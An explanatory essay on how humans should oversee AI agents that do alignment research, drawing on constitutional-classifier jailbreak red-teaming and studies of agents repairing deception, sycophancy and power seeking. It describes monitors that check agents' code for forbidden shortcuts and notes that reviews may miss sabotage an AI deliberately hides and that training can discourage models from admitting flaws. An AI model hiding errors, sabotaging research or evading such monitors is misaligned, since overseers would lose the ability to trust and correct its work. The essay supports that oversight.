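# Whether human oversight of automated alignment research should review ideas or artifacts

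## What there is to review: ideas, artifacts and behaviour

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI systems now do some of this work. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and improves on the results with little human help. Human oversight of such research means that people check some part of it before a developer relies on it, and views differ on which part they should check.

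Suppose an AAR produces a dataset of two thousand short conversations, accompanied by a page of explanation. A model trained on the conversations lies less often in the usual tests of honesty and does everything else about as well as before. A researcher at the company must decide whether to use them to train the next model. She could read the page and judge whether the explanation makes sense. She could read the conversations, which would take about four working days at a minute each. Or she could train a model on them and test it for longer than the AAR did, with more unusual tests.

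The example is close to real cases. Anthropic had one of its Claude models repair alignment failures in an early version of a stronger one, and the winning solution was a set of just over 2,000 training examples. The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), covers ten kinds of failure, including deception.

### How developers shape a model after pretraining

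Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to change how the model behaves.

The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), who built an agent to automate the process, write that a person has usually done it by identifying a safety risk, defining the desired behaviour and then creating datasets to fine-tune the model.

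For many qualities, nobody can write out the ideal answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. A preference dataset records such judgements. Each entry contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one, chosen by either a person or an AI model applying written principles. Developers use these entries to train a reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. In the standard set-up, if two answers score a and b, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the first is σ(a − b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of two points corresponds to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

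In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the scores favour something the developers didn't intend, the model learns that too. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example that matters for automated research. He says this kind of training discourages a model from pointing out problems in its own work, because admitting them lowers its reward.

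A classifier sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Developers can use one to screen training data, grade answers, or block certain prompts to a finished model and certain replies from it. A classifier used for blocking keeps running alongside the model for as long as people use it, whereas a preference dataset or reward model is used only during training, to shape the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output).

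### One technique in three forms

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes work done by humans, in enough detail to show what a reviewer can learn from its ideas, artifacts and behaviour. The work aimed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safety training should prevent. Its main targets were universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

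The idea behind constitutional classifiers is short. Developers write down in ordinary language what a model may and may not discuss, have a language model generate many prompts and answers on both sides of the line, and train classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The full list of forbidden subjects for chemical weapons covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A longer list of permitted subjects includes the chemistry of baking and wastewater treatment. It also includes phishing scams and counterfeit money, because these classifiers have a single purpose and other safeguards cover other crimes.

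Anyone who can read can review such a list and spot a missing category or object to where a line is drawn. Sharma and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method, since the rules make the classifiers' "intended behavior" interpretable, though reading the rules does not show whether the classifiers follow them.

A technical reader can also check some of the engineering on paper. One classifier examines the prompt. A second, the output classifier, scores the answer token by token as the model writes it, and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. During training, the developers compare the output classifier's estimate at every point in a text with the label of the whole text, and add up the errors. They gradually replace the estimate at each point with the highest estimate so far. A reader can understand the reason for this without any data. The system cannot take back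 a decision to stop, so one score above the threshold is enough to end the answer.

A reviewer can also see the design's weak point from its written description. A classifier given only the answer may fail to flag a reply in disguised language that makes sense only alongside the prompt. The team knew this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code, but reading the design could not show whether this fix would work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the input classifier, and replaces it with one that evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

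The artifacts are the synthetic dataset and the classifiers trained on it. To make the dataset, Sharma and colleagues had a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests write prompts and answers for every category. They filtered out stray refusals, then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks. Data from these attacks improved the prototype classifiers, but the team left it out of the later chemical-weapons version because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisy. The same line in a description of the method, "add automatically generated attacks", was therefore good advice only for the prototype. The team learned this from preliminary experiments. A patient person might also have found the problem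 by comparing a sample of the examples with the rules, but could not have found it from the rules alone.

Reading the whole dataset would still not tell a reviewer how the classifier behaves. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the model they started from. Starting from a pretrained model gave better classifiers than starting from one that had already been through safety training, probably because safety training had given the second model a broader notion of harm. They also found that adding the examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness against attacks by over 40%, which a reviewer would not be likely to predict from reading those harmless examples. The extra examples probably helped the classifier distinguish permitted from prohibited content, which matters when developers set the threshold to avoid blocking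 harmless questions.

Reviewers can also examine how the system behaves once it runs. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, although nothing in its rules called for that. The improved method, with better thresholds, more data and a longer permitted list, cut refusals to about 1.74% on the prototype's subject matter. The chemical-weapons version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. On a large set of synthetic jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. But the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. A working chemist would therefore see more wrongful refusals than the average rates suggest.

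The team also paid people to try to break the prototype, a practice known as red teaming. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. One report looked like a success at first, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error was in the code connecting the classifier to the model, so even a perfect inspection of the rules, examples and weights could have missed it. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions, and by the end of the week one entry had produced a universal jailbreak.

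The four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared are the clearest example of how far behaviour can vary under one idea. All four use classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attack queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Compute cost relative to the first system |
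|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production version, with a first check on the model's internal activations | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

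The cost figures are reliable, and the differences between them are large. The vulnerability rates are less certain, because one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is worse than the first system's measured rate. The result also depends on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

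### Three positions

The idea is the mechanism of a result, stated in prose, formulas or pseudocode, together with the reason it should work. The artifact is what a research run produces for use in training, such as a dataset, a reward model or a classifier. Behaviour is what a model does after training with the artifact or, if the artifact is a classifier guarding a system, what that system does. The positions below are reconstructed from the arguments of several researchers, few of whom frame the choice in exactly this way.

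People who favour reviewing ideas want each result to come with a summary that states the idea and the evidence clearly enough for a human researcher to follow and challenge them. Humans would then review the summary, while AI systems and automated tests check the details of the artifact.

Advocates of reviewing artifacts want humans to inspect the dataset, reward model or classifier itself, because the artifact is what changes the next model. If an artifact is too large to read, people would sample from it or search it with AI tools.

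On the behavioural view, humans should judge a method by testing the model trained with it, including on held-out benchmarks, which the AAR could not access while developing the method. If the model behaves well under sufficiently demanding tests, developers may use the method even if no one can explain it.

Reviewers can also examine the researcher that did the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluation that focuses on an output from evaluation that focuses on the process behind it, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. His example is a manager who checks an employee's code. The check may be good enough to catch accidental bugs but still miss bugs that the employee wants to hide, so its value depends on what the manager knows about the employee. The same holds for an AAR under any of the three positions. If a reviewer spends two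 hours on a dataset and finds no problems, that result is stronger evidence that the dataset is sound when there is independent reason to think the AAR was not trying to slip something in.

### What human involvement is for

People who disagree about what to review sometimes want different things from review. One purpose is to catch errors, whether honest mistakes or sabotage. Reviewing ideas, artifacts or behaviour can serve this purpose, but each catches different errors. A reviewer can check the rules for a missing category, the data for supposedly benign examples that are not, and a running system for the 128 tokens.

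Steering is a separate purpose of review. Someone has to decide how many harmless questions a company's model should refuse in exchange for fewer successful attacks, which failures to work on next, and what counts as harm. None of these decisions has a technically correct answer. A reviewer who steers needs to see the aims and the trade-offs, so a list of rules and a table of refusal rates are more useful to her than ten thousand training examples. She can steer reasonably well even if she misses many bugs.

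The last purpose is to keep enough understanding among humans that they could take over the research or recognise that it should stop. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. He thinks AI systems could do research at the level of top human experts without reaching that point. Humans could, for instance, evaluate the work as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem. This requires people who still know the field well enough to recognise a problem, knowledge they build up over many results. Ideas contribute most to that knowledge and test scores least. A person who knows only that the production classifier let one serious attack through in 198,000 tries could not rebuild the classifier or say why the next attack succeeded.

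This purpose is also the easiest to neglect, because skipping it doesn't make any single result worse. Anthropic ran nine AARs in parallel in one study, and adding a tenth would not increase the number of methods a human team can study closely. Whether AI development would have to slow down for people to keep up depends on which of these purposes review has to serve.

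## What automated alignment researchers have produced so far

Anthropic ran nine AARs in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model has to learn from a small model's labels, which are often wrong. A good training method makes the stronger model more accurate than the small one. The small model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported the results. A second Anthropic study, on repairing ten kinds of alignment failure, followed in August.

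### Weak-to-strong supervision

Most of the work used a task that reward models also perform, predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, small enough that a training run took less than two hours. Each AAR was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with a sandbox for running code. The agents shared findings on a forum, exchanged code, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes.

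The team also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. According to Anthropic's summary, one agent was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to reweight the training data. Beyond that, the agents planned their own research. When the team ran nine agents without directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

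The score is called "performance gap recovered" (PGR). It measures how far a method lifts the student from its teacher's level towards the level it would reach with correct labels:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the student trained with the method, and C is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A method that leaves the student less accurate than its teacher has a negative PGR.

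Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The AARs reached 0.97 within five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the two humans were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods before a final test. Results on new tasks are better evidence.

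The team therefore took two methods that the agents found on the chat task and applied them to judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to add or remove components. The better method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code.

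Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the AARs' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how the 0.97 method would have done in production.

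### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave each of ten alignment failures to a team of five automated alignment researchers, this time running Claude Opus 4.8. The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing.

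Four other agents first surveyed the literature on each failure. For up to 48 hours, each AAR then repeatedly chose a method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a model of two to seven billion parameters for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the AAR could read the scores and code of the rest of its team before trying again. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or on answers from the AAR itself or any larger model, so that improvements had to come from the method. Across the ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

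Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the team calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, as a share of that gap. The AAR's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose a model starts at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on three honesty benchmarks and training brings it to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.64. It has closed 0.30 of the 0.60 gap on the first, 0.25 of 0.50 on the second and 0.04 of 0.40 on the third, so the shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.29, compared with an ordinary average of about 0.37. If the third score had not improved, the geometric mean would have been zero, however large the other gains.

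Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark. Some of these benchmarks differed more than others from the ones the agents had optimised. For prompt injection, the agents had to improve resistance in simple text tasks, and the held-out benchmark tested a model using tools. For power seeking, the held-out test was a set of unseen games from the benchmark the agents had optimised.

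The gains persisted when the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and questions the model being tested, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation.

Optimising several benchmarks at once seems to have been important for finding methods that generalise. When a team of AARs optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

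In two longer runs, twelve AARs spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of failure at once, first in a model with 32 billion parameters and then in one with 72 billion. Petri's judge rates behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. Both models improved on every kind of failure but remained well short of the safe end of the scale.

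### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures, and they had up to eight hours per idea. The team then implemented each idea and trained models with three random seeds. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

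The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The AARs' result for each failure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate how good a method is. A single attempt is especially risky under the geometric mean, because an idea scores zero overall if one benchmark does not improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's general abilities.

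Anthropic's most striking results are on deception, where the AARs closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs and six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But according to the same summary, the AARs' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Most of the difference between the averages therefore reflects how much the human ideas varied when nobody could test and fix them.

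Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when they started from a human idea. They compared 30 new runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference in performance. This suggests that the agents did not need a human to propose a method. But humans had still chosen the failures and checked the benchmarks, and both groups of agents had access to the same published research, most of which humans wrote.

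A later version of the paper makes more cautious claims. Its title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The abstract now describes the human methods as "one-shot". The conclusion now says the AARs' methods "largely" preserved general capabilities, while the earlier version left out "largely". The main findings are the same in both versions.

### Results that fit on a page

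Having humans review ideas works only if the results of automated research can be summarized as ideas. Wen and colleagues provide good evidence that many can. They give pseudocode for five of the AARs' methods, none longer than about a page, and each method's central mechanism can be explained in a sentence or two.

| Method | Mechanism | PGR on chat task |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Favour examples on which the teacher agrees with a signal found inside the student, then adjust the student until its answers are confident and do not depend on the order of the options | 0.93 |
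| EM posterior | Estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong, correct its labels using the student's own opinion, train and repeat | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Train on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar texts | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Train first on the examples the teacher is most confident about, then more gently on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Measure how well the student learns each example, and make the labels less certain for the 40% it learns worst | 0.62 |

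A summary captures almost all of the MDL curriculum but omits more of the top method in the table, which also trains sixteen versions of the student and discards the most extreme predictions when combining them. Wen and colleagues call some of the ideas "alien", giving overlap density as their example, but say they could still understand and verify the agents' solutions in far less time than proposing them would have taken.

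A reader can work out from such a description that the EM posterior method will be useless wherever the student's probabilities before training contain little information. Before training, the student assigns a probability to each of two answers being the better one. The method estimates how often the teacher mislabels similar examples, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher's label is B, and its labels are right 70% of the time on similar examples. If the student puts an 80% probability on A, the combined estimate favours A by 63% to 37%, so the method overturns the teacher's label. If the student puts 50% on each answer, the estimate is 70% for B, which adds nothing to the teacher's label.

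A reviewer who knew the literature would have immediately recognised most of the approaches in August. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In two of the ten runs, the agents switched to preference optimisation midway because it was working better than plain fine-tuning.

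Such clustering also happens when AI agents only propose research. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human papers in the same research areas and found the AI ideas substantially more concentrated. In the August study, clustering was hard to prevent. When the team gave five AARs five different human ideas about jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about twenty methods. A filter that rejected unoriginal proposals pushed the agents towards more novel methods, but the results were mixed. In Petri, the novel winning method did much better than the usual winner on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

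Familiarity helps a reviewer, and so does evidence about which part of a method made the difference. For sycophancy, the August team repeated the search with some options removed. The best result closed 26.4% of the gap when the agents could use any training method, but only 4.5% when they were limited to ordinary fine-tuning, even though they could generate whatever training data they liked. Restricting them to public datasets gave 6.0%. When the team then allowed one additional training objective, the best result rose to 18.7%.

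The additional objective uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. In one version, the copy receives a question alone, while the student, the model being trained, receives the same question with the user's mistaken opinion. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities, so the student learns to answer as if the user had given no opinion. The divergence is the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the copy's. This counts fully as an idea, because a person can read it, see why it should reduce sycophancy, and write it down in one line. The objective accounts for about two thirds of the difference between 4.5% and 26.4%.

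That experiment covered one failure in one two-billion-parameter model, with a single run for each restriction, and the team did not check the restricted methods on held-out tests. The finding that larger training sets did not generally help is based on more of the study. Typical training sets ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten failures, size had almost no correlation with a method's score. Power seeking was the one clear exception, with the worst tenth of methods using 286 examples on average and the best tenth using 530. The weak correlations don't prove that adding data to a given method would be useless, because the better methods differed in other ways too.

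How well a result can be summarized also depends on how much detail counts as part of the idea. On deception, the best human proposal and the best AAR method had the same core, so a one-sentence summary would not distinguish them. Both aimed to get the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target.

The AAR's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. The model had to continue after the true statement and correct the false one. The pairs were meant to keep the model from learning to contradict everything a user says. Nobody tested how much of the AAR's lead came from these pairs, and some of the lead probably came from having so many attempts. But a reviewer would want the pairs in the summary, and there were many more refinements like them. The complete method combined six families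 of examples, each with its own quantity and weight.

Agents keep adding refinements as they work. In April, the methods became more complex at first, by measures that included code and pseudocode length. Then complexity levelled off while PGR continued to rise. In August, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of every proposal, and the ratings rose throughout the run on all ten failures. Later methods also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Some of the added complexity may therefore have made methods harder to review without making them better. Wen and colleagues are less worried about this in their own study because their agents usually tested components separately and removed those that had no effect.

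### Results that consist of data

In the August experiment closest to real AI development, Claude Sonnet 5 made a dataset to repair a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Chen and colleagues allowed Sonnet 5 only to create training data, to keep each attempt quick and cheap. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

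"Fine-tune on examples of good behaviour from templates and public sources" describes this solution, but it would also describe many of the attempts that did worse. The result also seems at odds with the sycophancy experiment, in which agents that could change only the data achieved very little, although the two scores come from different tests and are not directly comparable. One possible explanation is that the sycophancy experiment used a very small model, whereas a strong model that has already had some alignment training may need only a few good examples to change its behaviour. If so, data will account for more of what AARs contribute at the frontier than the small-model experiments suggest.

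The 65% needs some qualification, because it was the score the agent had been trying to raise and the best of more than 50 attempts. The early checkpoint had also already received some supervised training, including on alignment-relevant data, so the 2,400 examples were building on that. Anthropic says the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. Chen and colleagues do not make that claim, but they compare the 2,400 examples with published training pipelines for other models. One used about 300,000 preference pairs, roughly 125 times as many, and another used 1.4 million human comparisons, roughly 580 times as many.

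A3, the agent that Zhang and colleagues described in March 2026, also works mainly by producing data. It starts from a single example of bad behaviour and forms a hypothesis about the kind of prompt that causes it. It generates variations on the hypothesis, writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Ten rounds produce between 2,000 and 2,400 prompts. The agent holds back some hypotheses for testing and fine-tunes the model on data from the others, mixed with ordinary training data. It repeatedly adjusts the proportions to reduce bad behaviour without making the model too cautious.

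A3 reduced a seven-billion-parameter model's failure rate on an outside sycophancy benchmark from 68% to 42% and raised its score on a political neutrality test from 45.7% to 70.4%. The model's scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

A3's sycophancy data includes conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer and the model should keep its answer, and others in which the model's first answer was wrong and it should admit the mistake. The outcome depended heavily on quantities that this description omits. When the researchers reused the first model's training settings on Llama 3.1 with a random mix of examples, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by using ordinary examples for 85% of the training data, but it then reduced sycophancy only modestly.

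Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned their original model on an existing sycophancy dataset by Wei and colleagues. This raised the failure rate. Nearly all the August agents adopted an approach to sycophancy that appears to come from the same work by Wei and colleagues, and they obtained improvements. The August methods had the target model write its own answers and often used more elaborate training objectives, and the models and tests also differed, so there is no way to tell which change mattered most. Still, a reviewer who had approved the published idea would have approved both the helpful and the harmful version.

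Outside alignment research, agents can also achieve strong results without new ideas. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 turning a pretrained four-billion-parameter model into a useful assistant. They raised its average on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version released by the model's developer. On a held-out set of similar tasks, they reached 48.2 against the developer's 47.9. They did this by combining known methods and fixing problems that their measurements revealed. An expert would find little new in a one-page list of the methods, and the value of the work is in the many corrections.

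### Why readable ideas did not always transfer

The EM posterior method was the April idea that Wen and colleagues tried in production, and they had understood it well. They say it carried over naturally enough in principle. In practice, the model's untrained predictions about the production data were too weak to correct many labels. As the worked example shows, the method then adds nothing to the teacher's labels.

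Reviewing the idea could have been useful here, because a careful reader could have identified this dependence and asked for a measurement of the student's opinions on the new data before anyone ran the full experiment. But the reader could not have known the result of that measurement, however clear the explanation was. The same problem affected the method that worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

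Wen and colleagues suspect that the production result was partly their fault. They asked the model for its opinion in only one way, by having it choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence about AARs in general. But *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which trains models to generate research ideas and tests them automatically, also warns that the best ideas from small experiments may not work at larger scales or on other datasets.

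Judgements of AI research proposals show a similar gap between how well they are explained and how likely they seem to succeed. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), expert reviewers compared AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals scored 4 points lower on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. The success scores are predictions, so they don't show how the proposals would have performed.

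The August methods transferred better than the April ones, both to larger models and to new tests, though their descriptions were no simpler. The agents had optimised several benchmarks at once, which probably explains more of the difference than simplicity does. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the team avoided the transfer problem by letting the agent work directly on the large model. If that becomes the normal way to use AARs, every new model will come with a new dataset, and approval of the idea behind the previous dataset will be less useful.

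### Small models and measurable failures

Apart from the Opus 4.8 experiment and the two week-long runs, the successful results come from models with at most seven billion parameters, or somewhat larger ones used to check the same methods. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model may well go through afterwards. Short experiments are also better suited to studying failures that appear quickly. An agent can try hundreds of methods when each takes half an hour, but some failures may emerge only after a model has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

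Every result also depends on a score that a computer can calculate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research has no such score, so researchers have to use proxies, which are measurable substitutes for the property they care about. Errors could go unnoticed on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, even if the AI agents were not trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues cite this argument when they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

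Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he points out that researchers can already measure progress in many areas, including weak-to-strong supervision (through PGR) and production alignment (through automated auditing). For other areas, he suggests writing a detailed scoring guide, letting AARs optimise against it, and improving the guide until it is hard to exploit. This would widen the range of problems that AARs can work on. However, PGR requires correct labels, which Wen and colleagues had and could hide from the agents. Nobody will have those labels when humans supervise a system that knows more than they do.

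## The case for reviewing ideas through legible summaries

When nobody has correct labels to score a method against, a reviewer can still read the argument for the method and look for flaws in it. She can do this before anyone trains a model, when rejecting the method wastes almost no work. To do this, she needs a legible summary of the idea and the evidence.

An approved idea can also be reused on later models. Chen and colleagues found that 74% of the methods in their August study trained the target model on text it had written itself. Running such a method on next year's model produces a different dataset. Someone who had reviewed the old dataset line by line would have to start again, whereas someone who had reviewed the method would mainly have to check whether its assumptions still held. The study's best human proposal on deception was designed for this kind of reuse. It generates new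 data from whichever model the developers are training and sets its thresholds as proportions instead of absolute counts.

Reading ideas is also quick. If a careful reading of a method's description takes half an hour, one person could read about the winning methods for all ten failures in the August study in an afternoon. At a minute each, the 300,000 preference pairs in one published training pipeline would take that person two and a half working years. The saving is smaller for the 2,400 examples that repaired the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which one person could read in a week at the same pace.

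Finally, people can steer research most easily through ideas. A reviewer can read a page on how firmly a model should hold to an answer when a user objects, instead of inferring that decision from thousands of training conversations.

All of this assumes that the summary is accurate and leaves out nothing important. Researchers have built or proposed several ways to check.

### The mini-paper rule

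Before training a model, each AAR in the August study had to write what Chen and colleagues call a mini-paper. It included a title, an abstract, the motivation, and a discussion of related work with at least five references. The AAR also had to state the training objective and its formula, describe the data and how it would construct them, list the training settings, and declare that its method followed the rules on outside models and benchmark data.

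A mini-paper contains no results. The system freezes the text under a permanent identifier before the AAR sees a score, then posts the same text next to the score. With around 150 attempts at each failure, an AAR could otherwise easily find a method that happened to score well and invent a reason for it afterwards. Freezing the text doesn't remove this problem entirely. An AAR reads the scores of earlier methods before writing its next paper, so its explanations can still drift towards whatever has scored well.

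A monitor then compares the mini-paper with the code. It rejects the method if the code does anything materially different from the description, or if the description omits a detail that a reader would need to reproduce the run, such as how the AAR built the data. A separate monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts. The evaluator scores only approved code, and if the AAR edits the code, the new version needs its own approval.

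Chen and colleagues print an abridged mini-paper on sycophancy that shows how much a reader can criticise on paper. The method asks the model a question, then challenges its answer with a stock reply such as "Are you sure?" The model writes two continuations, one that holds to its answer and one that gives in. Training uses direct preference optimisation, which works on such pairs without a separate reward model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

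loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(h / h₀) − log(g / g₀)])

Here h is the model's probability of writing the continuation that holds firm, g is its probability of writing the one that gives in, and h₀ and g₀ are the same probabilities before training. The loss starts at about 0.693. If training doubles h and halves g, the loss falls to 0.626, as intended. But the formula depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If training halves h and cuts g to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls further, to 0.616, although the model has become less likely to give the answer the developers wanted.

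A reviewer can find that weakness on paper, and it does occur in practice. The best human proposal on deception avoided preference training because of it, citing an experiment in which this kind of training lowered a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The reviewer could also notice that the abridged description mentions no filter for wrong first answers, so the method might teach the model to defend its mistakes. Neither objection shows that the method will fail. Most of the AARs' methods for power seeking used preference optimisation, and the best of them worked well. But researchers can use each objection to decide what to measure.

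The format does not guarantee that a paper is easy to read. The best human proposal on deception is to train the model to answer a pressured request as it would answer the plain one, and its title explains this in ordinary words. The AAR called its version "a truth-value-gated consistency adapter for pressure-invariant honesty". The monitor would accept both, since it checks whether a description matches the code, not whether a researcher can understand it.

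### Compactification

The 1,601 papers are short, but at half an hour each, one person would need about 20 working weeks to read them, much longer than the AARs took to write them. So someone or something has to condense them further.

One option is to have an AI agent choose the most important papers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute point out that humans would then have to trust the agent's judgement of what is important. They suggest research into compactification, in which an agent would periodically write a small number of new research outputs meant to convey the findings of the whole body of research. A separate agent would read only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The compactification would score higher when those predictions were better, and developers could train agents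 to raise that score.

Suppose the original research contains 200 experiments, each testing whether a method reduced a failure. An agent correctly predicts 120 of the outcomes from general knowledge alone and 170 with the summary, so the summary supplied 50 of the 80 answers the agent was missing. Without the first score, the summary would get credit for outcomes that any competent agent could already predict.

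Such a test would reward content over polish. A reader might approve of a fluent summary that omitted every failed experiment, but the predicting agent would get those experiments wrong. Bowkis and colleagues also expect compactification to help with the overall safety assessment, the estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe. That estimate is hard to make from hundreds of papers whose errors may be related, and easier from a few.

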